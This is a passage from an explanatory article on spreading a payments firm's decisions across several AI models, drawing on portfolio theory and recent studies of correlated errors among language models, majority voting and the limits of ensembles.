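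This conclusion depends on how many errors the firm can survive. If it could survive only 100, a fault in any one of the three models would usually ruin it, and the equal split would raise the monthly risk of ruin from 1% to nearly 3%. If it could survive 350, a fault in A would almost never ruin it even if A did all the work, and the split would add errors for no benefit. Splitting the work helps when the firm could survive a fault that affects part of its work but not one that affects all of it.

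Splitting the work between two models can lower volatility but raise the risk of ruin. Giving half to each of A and B reduces volatility from about 28 errors a month to 20. But a fault in A then leads to about 165 errors, and one in B to about 160, so either will probably ruin the firm. If the models' faults are separate, the monthly risk of ruin is about 1.7%, compared with 1% for A alone. To keep the expected errors from one fault below the level that would ruin it, the firm must give no model more than about 440 of the 1,000 decisions, and somewhat fewer if it wants a margin for bad luck.

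### How far the comparison with investing holds

An investor may have decades of daily prices for estimating correlations, but the payments firm has only one observation a month, and almost every month passes without a fault. If common faults occur in 0.3% of months, there is an 83% chance that five years of records contain none, and the firm would probably have replaced all three models by then. It therefore cannot estimate β from its own history, and a record with no common faults is poor evidence that the models fail independently.

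Better data on pairs of models would not settle the matter either. Suppose three models each fail on 10 questions out of 100, and each pair has two failures in common. All three models fail together on two questions if every pair shares the same two, but on none if each pair shares a different two. The pairwise correlations are identical in both cases. Chen makes this point about any group of three or more models.

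For the payments firm, the difference could cancel most of the benefit of the split. The beta-factor calculation treated all common faults as a single event that hits all three models, with a probability of 0.3%. Suppose instead that A and B share one type of fault, A and C another, and B and C a third, each with a probability of 0.3%. Any two models would be about as likely to fail together as before, but any of the three events would ruin the firm, so the monthly risk would be about 0.9%, almost as high as with A alone. Assuming that common faults disable all the models at once therefore makes the split look safer here, even though the assumption sounds cautious.

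Correlations may also rise when conditions are bad. Models that make different mistakes on familiar invoices could all fail on a new type of fraud that was absent from their training data. Chen found something similar within the mathematics test. A standard credit-risk formula, fitted to the correlations between pairs of models, predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. Matching that result would require a correlation of 0.89 in the formula instead of the measured 0.78. The estimate depends on only 17 problems. The excess of shared failures over the prediction disappears for groups of two models and grows with the size of the group, so a firm with three models should expect a smaller effect than one with dozens.

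An investor can also divide money into almost any proportions, while a firm must assign each payment whole to one model. If one payment of $10 million makes up half of the month's stakes, the model that decides it will carry at least half the stakes however the firm divides the rest. The firm can lower the chance of error on that payment, break it into instalments or require a second approval, but spreading the other payments among models does not protect it.

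Using a weaker model alongside a stronger one also adds errors every month, whether or not a fault ever occurs. An investor can sometimes diversify without a similar loss, because two shares may have the same expected return. Markowitz accepted that one security could have both a much higher return and a lower variance than all the others, in which case the investor should hold only that one, but he expected this to be unusual. It may be more common among AI models, since a model that is better at a task may also be less likely to break down when the inputs change.

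Diversifying can reduce each firm's risk but increase the risk to the economy if many firms copy the same mix, because they become more alike.

### Equal shares or optimised ones

Once a firm has decided to spread its work, it could calculate the exact shares that minimise the risk. Markowitz's method extends to any number of models. *Driver Identification and PCA Augmented Selection Shrinkage Framework* (2025) uses it to combine forecasts of Nordic electricity prices, with weights of

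w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1),

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the forecasts' errors and 1 is a column of ones. The formula gives the lowest possible variance if Σ is correct. In practice the user has to estimate Σ, and the formula gives extra weight to any forecast whose errors happened to be small or happened to cancel out the others'. This is close to the optimizer's curse, in which the apparent winner owes part of its lead to luck.

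In finance, the problem is serious enough that dividing money equally between assets is hard to beat. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 ways of optimising a portfolio, using seven sets of market data. They judged each method on periods it had not used for its estimates. None of the 14 was consistently better, whether measured by return relative to volatility, the certain return an investor would accept in place of the risky one, or the amount of trading. From figures for the US stock market, they calculated that the optimised methods would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Palomar (2024), in *Portfolio Optimization*, reports that most practitioners adjust Markowitz's basic method with rules of thumb or avoid it altogether.

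According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), uncertainty about the weight adds var(ŵ) × var(y₁ − y₂) to the variance of a combination of two forecasts, where ŵ is the estimated weight and y₁ and y₂ are the forecasts. Equal weights avoid this term because they are not estimated. They may not be optimal, but they are often closer to the true optimum than estimated weights are.

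A compromise, called shrinkage, is to calculate the optimised shares and then move them part of the way towards equal ones. If the optimised shares for three models are 70%, 20% and 10%, moving them halfway gives about 52%, 27% and 22%. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) describes a version in which how far to move them is calculated from the data.

The payments firm has a good reason to stay close to equal shares. Suppose it gives 400 decisions each to A and B and only 200 to C to reduce errors. The average falls from 32.7 errors a month to 30.7. But a fault in A would now lead to about 140 errors, and bad luck would push the total past the limit of 150 about one time in seven. If faults are separate, the monthly risk of ruin rises about eightfold, from 0.03% to about 0.25%. The firm also could not know in advance how much a fault would raise error rates. If they rose to 35%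 instead of 30%, any fault in A or B would probably ruin it.

This does not justify giving every model on the market an equal share. DeMiguel and colleagues compared ways of dividing money among assets, which don't make payment errors as models do. A firm can measure differences in models' usual error rates with a few thousand test cases, far more easily than it can measure the correlation between rare faults, and it should use those measurements to exclude clearly inferior models. It has much less information to justify unequal shares among the rest.

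### Portfolio methods for choosing AI models

Recent work on AI models has borrowed several of these ideas, usually to choose models for a single request. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) considers which models to consult when the budget allows only k. If their errors are independent, the best choice is the k most accurate models. If their errors are correlated, a less accurate model may help more than a stronger one that repeats the others' mistakes.

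*CopRoute* (2026) describes a router that accounts for this by picking a set of models to call, subject to a limit on the probability that all of them are wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time, so the pair meets a limit of 2%. If half of each model's errors are shared, both are wrong at least 5% of the time, and the router has to pick a different set. Even when a set meets the limit, a correct answer in it helps only if something can identify that answer.

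Other routers protect against bad outcomes without considering correlation. *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each model's estimated quality with the lower end of a range of plausible values. Its router would choose a model with an estimated accuracy of 97% and a range of 96% to 98% over one with an estimate of 98% and a range of 93% to 99%. This reduces the danger of trusting a model on little evidence. But the router could still send every request to the chosen model, leaving the firm exposed to a fault in it.

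In *R2V Agent* (2026), a small model works through a task, and a router decides at each step whether to call a large one. The researchers trained the router on CVaR, a measure of tail loss, as well as average cost, so that it would avoid policies that have a low average cost but fail badly on the hardest disturbed versions of a task. This should make the system call the large model more readily when a failure would be severe. But reducing the tail loss on each task this way can increase the firm's dependence on that one model across all its tasks.

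*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses "portfolio" to mean a small set of models selected to suit users with different preferences, such as speakers of different languages, rather than to reduce risk. The models in such a portfolio could serve every user well and still all fail on the same day.

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 AI agents construct investment portfolios by different methods and another agent acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if all the agents run on the same model, their apparent diversity may amount to "a single hidden bet". The risk is greater when the agents judge one another's proposals than in the portfolio calculations, which ordinary deterministic programs carry out. The paper suggests testing for this risk by rerunning the system with different model families assigned to different groups of methods.

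## Finding out whether different models make the same mistakes

A second model protects a firm from the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make them too. The firm can check this by testing both models on past cases whose correct answers its staff have verified, and recording which cases each model gets wrong. It should use its own cases, because the overlap in errors varies from task to task. In Chen's tests, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 on mathematics problems and 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions, though the two averages came from different sets of models.

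### A test on 1,000 past payments

Suppose models A, B and C from the payments example each decide the same 1,000 past payments. A gets 20 wrong, B 30 and C 40.

| Pair | Joint errors if the models were unrelated | Joint errors in the test | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 10 | 0.39 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 12 | 0.41 |
| B and C | 1.2 | 14 | 0.38 |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two lists of right and wrong answers:

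φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the two error rates, and p_AB is the share of cases that both models get wrong. For A and B, φ is (0.010 − 0.0006) / 0.0239, or 0.39.

The average phi of the three pairs is also 0.39. From this the firm can calculate the effective number of votes, which is how many fully independent models would carry as much information as these k models:

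k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39) ≈ 1.7

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to AI models that judge texts. At this correlation, a hundred models would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. The result does not predict how accurate a majority vote would be, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) cautions.

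Phi is harder to interpret when one model is more accurate than the other. Even if B repeated all 20 of A's errors, phi would be only 0.81, because B would still make 10 errors that A avoids. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) therefore divides phi by the highest value possible given the two models' error rates. It also calculates a more practical figure, the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing. B is right on 10 of A's 20 errors, so a firm that used B to check A's decisions could expect to catch about half of A's errors at best.

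Where several wrong answers are possible, the firm should also record how often two models give the same one. If A reads a $150 invoice as $1,500 and B reads it as $15,000, both are wrong, but their disagreement alerts the firm. If both read it as $1,500, the firm gets no warning from comparing their answers. A choice between releasing and blocking a payment has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

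Plain agreement is a misleading measure. A and B are both right or both wrong on 97% of the payments, but two models with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes would match on 95%. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which compares image-recognition systems with people, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For A and B, this is (0.970 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.39.

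In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of more than 65,000 Linux packages were relevant to cryptography. They estimated that the five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. But they correlated the models' answers, not their errors, so five models that were always right would count as one.

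### How few joint errors a test contains

Accurate models make few errors, so even a large test contains few joint ones. With 10 joint errors in 1,000 payments, the true phi for A and B could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.6. With 200 payments, the firm would expect A to make four errors and B six, with two in common. Phi would be 0.18 if it found one in common and 0.60 if it found three. About 13% of such tests would contain no joint errors, and the firm might then conclude that the models' errors were independent.

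*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) recommends bootstrapping to show this uncertainty. The analyst draws cases at random from the results, putting each one back, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the overlap. After repeating this many times, the analyst reports the range containing the middle 95% of the recalculated values. In simulations using the measure from *Beyond accuracy*, that range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. When the models were nearly perfect and the tests small, the estimates were also too low on average, so small tests can make accurate models look more independent than they are.

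A firm that keeps a record of A's mistakes can learn more from fewer cases. It can run B on 100 payments that A got wrong and count how many of the mistakes B repeats. If B repeats 50, the true share of A's mistakes that B would repeat is probably between 40% and 60%. Finding 100 of A's mistakes without the record would take about 5,000 ordinary payments. But the record includes only mistakes that someone noticed, and B may do worse on the others.

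Mistakes in the verified answers can make unrelated errors look correlated. If staff recorded the wrong answer for 10 of the 1,000 payments, models that decided those payments correctly would all appear to make the same errors. Two models with A's and B's error rates but unrelated errors would then have a phi of about 0.27. Someone should re-examine every case that several models appear to get wrong.

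The test should also ask for answers in the same form as the real work. At least one model had correctly answered each of Chen's multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen asked the questions again without showing the options, there were 10 out of 79 that no model got right.

Firms without verified answers can still detect some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a statement and its opposite separately. If two models both accept "this invoice is overdue" and "this invoice is not overdue", they have certainly made the same error. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models accepted in their written answers. It cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

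### Models from different companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). One leaderboard they used, Helm, had results for 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

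More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors roughly 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points and coming from the same company added about 7.

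Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A firm that used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend on two collections of questions, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. They used a more detailed measure, which uses the probability each model assigns to every option and subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group.

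The models in both studies are now old, but tests of 2026 models also show a large overlap in errors. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The three were about 92% accurate on average, and their errors correlated at 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 66% accurate, and their errors correlated at only 0.20.

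Among the leading commercial models, changing developer made little difference to how correlated the errors were. The average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. On a second set of 300 pairs, the Gemini models were no more accurate than the small ones, and their errors were only slightly more correlated (0.32 against 0.29).

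A test on financial documents, which are closer to the payments firm's work, found an even larger overlap. *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) had 44 models classify 483 passages from American companies' annual reports. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 wrong, and 27 of those were the same passages. If their errors were independent, they would have shared two or three. Their phi is about 0.75, so the two are worth 1.1 independent models, and either would have exposed only 8 of the other's 35 errors. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning. The experts who set the correct answers sometimes disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be debatable. For all but two passages, at least one of the 44 models gave the right answer, but the firm would still have had to identify it.

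*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) doesn't fit this pattern. It reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best-scoring models, across 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among eight weaker models. The 2026 evidence therefore supports Kim and colleagues' warning that accurate models from different companies can fail alike, but it doesn't show that they always do.

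Choosing a model from a different family doesn't guarantee much protection either. Chen's correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounted for only about half of this joint acceptance, and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so you learn much more by testing a particular pair than by knowing whether its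 models come from different families.

### Copies of the same model

Extra copies of one model usually add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet in a market on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies did not always agree, because a model chooses its words partly at random. But their errors correlated at 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies were still equivalent to fewer than 1.5. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

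Begin and colleagues also compared four model families outside the market. Separate runs of the same model correlated at 0.68 on average, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Runs of models from different families correlated at 0.40, so ten of them would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as low as between families, without a measurable loss of accuracy. However, these are small, older models, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, which may raise the correlations.

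One cause may be preference training, a late stage in which a model learns to favour responses that raters prefer. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. But preference training may not explain why different companies' models fail alike, because when Hossain and colleagues trained three different small models with a related method, the correlation between their errors fell slightly.

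Copies of one model also share more errors than distinct models do when the answer is a number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers were therefore worth 1.1 independent answers at the higher correlation and 1.65 at the lower one. Models from the same family did not clearly make more similar errors than models from different families.

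### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

A high correlation does not prove that models share a flaw. Suppose that 950 of a firm's 1,000 invoices are so clear that no model misreads them. The other 50 are smudged, and each model has a 50% chance of misreading each one, independently of the others. Each model makes about 25 errors, and any two models share about 12 or 13. Phi is 0.49 across all the invoices but zero among the smudged ones.

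Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that claims of excess agreement depend on what the researcher would expect from independent models. Kim and colleagues' baseline treats all wrong answers as equally likely, and Goel and colleagues' baseline takes account of accuracy. Neither allows for some questions being harder than others. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard data with a method from educational testing:

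probability that model j is right on question i = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i reflects how easy the question is, a_i is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Allowing for difficulty removed much of the excess correlation on Helm and made some of it slightly negative.

This does not show that the Helm models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models' answers. If all the models share a weakness, the method classifies the affected questions as hard and finds no remaining correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlation among them emerged as the researchers added other companies' models, which answered some questions differently. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account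 for any correlation.

Jo and colleagues do not resolve the Helm dispute. The Hugging Face leaderboard has a more varied set of models, and these fell into two clusters that neither accuracy nor subject matter explained well. The clusters matched the models' developers and families more closely, so Jo and colleagues conclude that those models share some flaws.

Other attempts to allow for difficulty have their own weaknesses. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain their trend. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each question, and this disagreement explained just 6.8% of the main test's shortfall from what independent judges would achieve. Hossain and colleagues measured it by how the small open-weight models performed, and adjusting for it barely changed the average correlation among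 the leading models, from 0.465 to 0.467. But the small models' errors had almost nothing in common with the leading models' errors, so this measure could hardly have explained the overlap even if difficulty caused it.

Models' errors can also correlate because the models are predicting the same outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlated at 0.77 on 568 questions about real events. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two models that gave every event a 50% chance would make the same error on each question, so their errors would correlate perfectly. Some of the 0.77 may therefore reflect the models' uncertainty about the same events rather than a shared bias.

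Another baseline accounts for models' habits, such as favouring the first option in a list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from their habits alone. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions, and for Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, the excess over this baseline could be due to chance.

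Jo and colleagues recommend choosing a varied set of models and questions, using theory to decide which baselines are reasonable, and checking whether the conclusion holds under each of them. The payments firm could calculate phi for all its invoices and then separately for clear and smudged ones. If the correlation nearly disappears within each group, as it does in the invented example, legibility explains most of the overall correlation.

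### Why shared difficulty still matters

A wrong payment costs the same whether the models share a flaw or the invoice was hard to read. The unadjusted phi of 0.49 is therefore the right one for judging how much a second model adds as a check, provided that future invoices resemble the test cases. In the example, all three models misread the same invoice about six times in 1,000. If each model's 25 errors had fallen on invoices at random, this would have happened about once in 64,000 invoices.

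The adjusted figure helps the firm choose a remedy. If legibility explains the overlap, the firm can ask suppliers for electronic invoices or send smudged ones to a person, since smudged invoices can usually be recognised in advance. If instead every model trusts a forged letterhead, the invoice won't look difficult, and another model with the same weakness would approve it too. The firm then needs a different kind of check, such as phoning the supplier on a number it already has.

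Splitting payments among models can also fail in a month with far more hard cases than usual. Only one model decides each payment, so two models never get the same payment wrong, but they can all make more errors in the same month. If a large supplier starts using a bad scanner and 600 of the month's 1,000 invoices arrive smudged, every model's error rate rises to 30%. The firm then makes about 300 errors however it divides the work, which is twice the number it can survive. The smudged invoices have the same effect as a fault common to all the models, even though none of the models has changed.

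Phi reflects only last year's mix of work, so it cannot substitute for β, the fraction of faults that affect all the models. The firm can check for this danger by comparing the models' error rates on each document type, language and currency it handles. Any that all the models handle poorly could cause a common fault if it became frequent, even if it is now too rare to affect phi much.

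## When a vote among models beats the best single model

Splitting payments among models limits how many payments one fault can affect, but it leaves each decision to a single model. The firm could instead have A, B and C each judge every payment, then follow the majority. This triples the number of model calls, but a vote can correct one model's mistake, which splitting the payments cannot do.

### The jury theorem

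The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for voting in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options. Suppose the members are equally accurate, each is right more often than not, and their errors are independent. Then the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If three members each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them err, which has a probability of

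3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

With nine members, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

If A, B and C erred independently, their majority would be wrong on only two or three payments in 1,000, while A alone is wrong on 20. In the firm's test, however, A and B shared 10 errors, A and C shared 12, and B and C shared 14. These add up to 36, but the sum counts a payment three times if all three models got it wrong. If T is the number of such payments, the vote makes

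36 − 2T errors

Given the test results, T could be anything from 2 to 10, so the vote makes between 16 and 32 errors. It beats A only if all three models fail together on at least nine payments. Failures shared by all three reduce the vote's errors because the number of payments on which each pair fails together is fixed here. When more of those paired failures fall on the same payments, there are fewer payments on which two wrong models outvote a right one.

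If T is 6, B and C correct A on four payments and wrongly overrule it on eight, so the vote makes 24 errors, four more than A alone.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when the other models are much weaker, even if their errors are independent. If A errs on 2% of payments and its two partners each err on 20%, the majority is wrong on 4.6%, mostly because both partners are wrong and outvote A.

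### Averaging estimates

Combining numbers is safer than combining votes. In 1995, Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published what researchers call the ambiguity decomposition. If several models estimate a quantity y and the group's answer is their mean, f̄, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)²

where f_i is model i's estimate. The group's squared error is therefore its members' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the mean.

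Suppose a delivery costs $100 and three models estimate $90, $104 and $112. Their squared errors average about 87, and their disagreement is about 83. The mean estimate is $102, with a squared error of 4, which is better than the best model's 16. If the first model estimates $110 instead of $90, its own error is just as large, but all three estimates are too high. Disagreement falls to about 12, and the mean's squared error rises to about 75.

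Disagreement can't be negative, so the mean is never worse than the members are on average. It can still be much worse than the best member, as the second case shows.

A majority vote can make more errors than any of the models in it. Suppose three models decide whether to approve the same ten payments, and each pair is wrong together on a different payment that the third model gets right. Each model is wrong twice, but the vote is wrong three times. Disagreement helps only when the minority is wrong, because the vote overrules the minority even when it is right.

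### Which models should vote

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu prove that, for true-or-false questions, the most accurate models always form the best group if their errors are independent. The proof assumes that the user combines the answers optimally, giving more weight to more accurate models.

When models make correlated errors, a group with lower average accuracy can do better than a more accurate one. One example is a medical question about axonal transport, the movement of material along a nerve fibre, which runs in both directions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, with an average accuracy of 72%, answered correctly by three votes to one. A group of the strongest models, averaging 81%, answered incorrectly because nearly all of its GPT models made the same mistake.

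That is a single question, chosen to illustrate the point. The full test by Turkmen and colleagues used 12 models and 8,366 medical statements. Their method adds whichever model contributes the most new information about the right answer. With five models, it selected GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its average error was 16.3%. Combining the five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, gave an error of 17.0%, about the same as GPT-5-chat alone.

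A method that put more weight on avoiding similar answers did no better. Its second model was Llama 3.1 8B, which was only 66% accurate, and its error levelled off at about 17.3%. On a general-knowledge test, six models chosen by the researchers' method had an error of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. These gains are small, and they depend on a lookup table, built from past questions with known answers, that shows which conclusion each pattern of answers supports. Each extra model doubles the number of patterns, and with all 13 models the error on the general-knowledge test rose to about 17%.

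### The error floor

Adding models can't remove errors that they share. Turkmen and colleagues represent this by giving each model a hidden score on every question:

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j

U is a shared component that is low when a question is hard for everyone, ξ_j is model j's own luck, and ρ is the latent correlation, the fraction of the score's variance that comes from U. Both components follow a standard normal distribution. A model errs when its score falls below a cutoff, set so that its accuracy is α. With an unlimited number of models, individual luck cancels out, and the majority is wrong whenever U alone is low enough to make more than half of them err. The probability of that is

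Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For an accuracy of 90% and a latent correlation of 0.5, this is

Φ(−1.28 / 0.707) = Φ(−1.81) ≈ 3.5%

The first few models bring most of the benefit:

| Models voting, each 90% accurate | Error if independent | Error if latent correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.6% |
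| 9 | 0.09% | 4.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 3.5% |

Latent correlation differs from phi, the correlation between models' lists of right and wrong answers. When each model is 90% accurate, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a phi of only about 0.25, so a phi that looks low can still imply a substantial floor on the vote's error rate. At a latent correlation of 0.8, the floor is 7.6%, so even a very large group removes only about a quarter of the errors a single model would make.

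The formula may overestimate how well a vote does on the hardest questions. Turkmen and colleagues found that their statistical model closely matched how often several AI models failed together on the medical statements. But the same kind of statistical model, even when fitted to each pair's own correlation, accounted for fewer than half of the mathematics problems that all 67 of Chen's AI models got wrong. A vote can't get those problems right, because none of the models gave the right answer.

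### Panels that lose to their best member

The nine models in Kohli's panel came from seven families, but their votes were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes on the main test. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither (MNLI and SNLI), and which of two explanations was more plausible (AlphaNLI). On these three tests, the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On a fourth test, RewardBench, the models judged which of two responses was better.

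| Test | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, leaving out one judge made Kohli's panel more accurate in six of the nine cases, and leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the MNLI result to only 72.2%, and no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

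The comparison favors the single model in one respect, because it picks the best judge after seeing the results. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so a firm that chose one at random would, on average, have done worse than the panel. Voting gives some protection against choosing a poor model, which matters most when the firm has too few test cases to know which of its models is better.

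A vote can also do worse than the best single model because it counts weak and strong models' answers equally. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and Manrique and colleagues attribute the result to these shared errors. But the weakest model was right on 57.7% of the questions, so unequal skill probably contributed as well.

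At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This figure overstates the group's ability, because when 15 models answer a four-option question, one may be right by luck. Identifying the model that is right is also hard. Chen tested four routers, which choose a model for each question, on a pool of 15 models. The best single model scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice for each question would have scored 96.7%. The most successful router captured about 9% of the possible gain, which could be due to chance. Another router, itself a language model, chose the strongest model every time.

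*RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy for cases in which several similar weak models outvote a strong one. A program estimates from each question how competent each model is likely to be, and weights the votes accordingly. The paper reports that this program clearly outperformed simpler methods at deciding whether a stored answer fitted a customer's question. However, it was trained on about 58,000 simulated questions, and few firms have that many verified decisions of one type.

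### How often three models beat the best of them

Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every group of three models from pools of 20 to 30. The vote beat the group's best member in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, in 4.68% on TruthfulQA, and in 0.61% on MuSiQue, where models combine facts from several paragraphs. In every group, another member was right on some question the best member missed. But the other two members wrongly overruled the best one 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected it.

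These figures describe groups that weren't chosen carefully. The models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 49% to 85%, so many groups combined a strong model with two weak ones. A firm also can't be certain which of its models is best. When Donghwan Kim used half the questions to identify each group's best model and the other half to compare it with the vote, the vote still won in only about 16%, 13% and 3% of groups on the three tests.

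Choosing the most diverse group would not have solved the problem. One apparent measure of diversity is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Across the groups, its correlation with the members' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so a designer who maximised it would mostly be selecting inaccurate models.

### When mixed groups win

The clearest account of when a second model helps comes from Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*. A weaker model can rescue the questions that it gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. It can spoil those that the stronger one gets right and it gets wrong. The two quantities are always related:

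answers at risk = answers the weaker model could rescue + gap in accuracy

In the payments test, B could fix 10 of A's errors but could also overturn 20 of A's correct decisions. The difference is 10 because B makes 10 more errors than A. If the number of errors B could fix stays the same, a wider gap between their error counts always puts more of A's correct decisions at risk.

Ali asked ten open-weight models each question 24 times and combined the answers of two models at a time, with 60% of the weight on the stronger one. On 3,000 graduate-level questions, the combined vote was right on about 34% of the questions that only the weaker model got right, and wrong on about 17% of those that only the stronger model got right. At those rates, the vote beats the stronger model when the gap in accuracy between the two is smaller than the share of questions that only the weaker one gets right.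 A and B would roughly break even if the rates carried over to payments.

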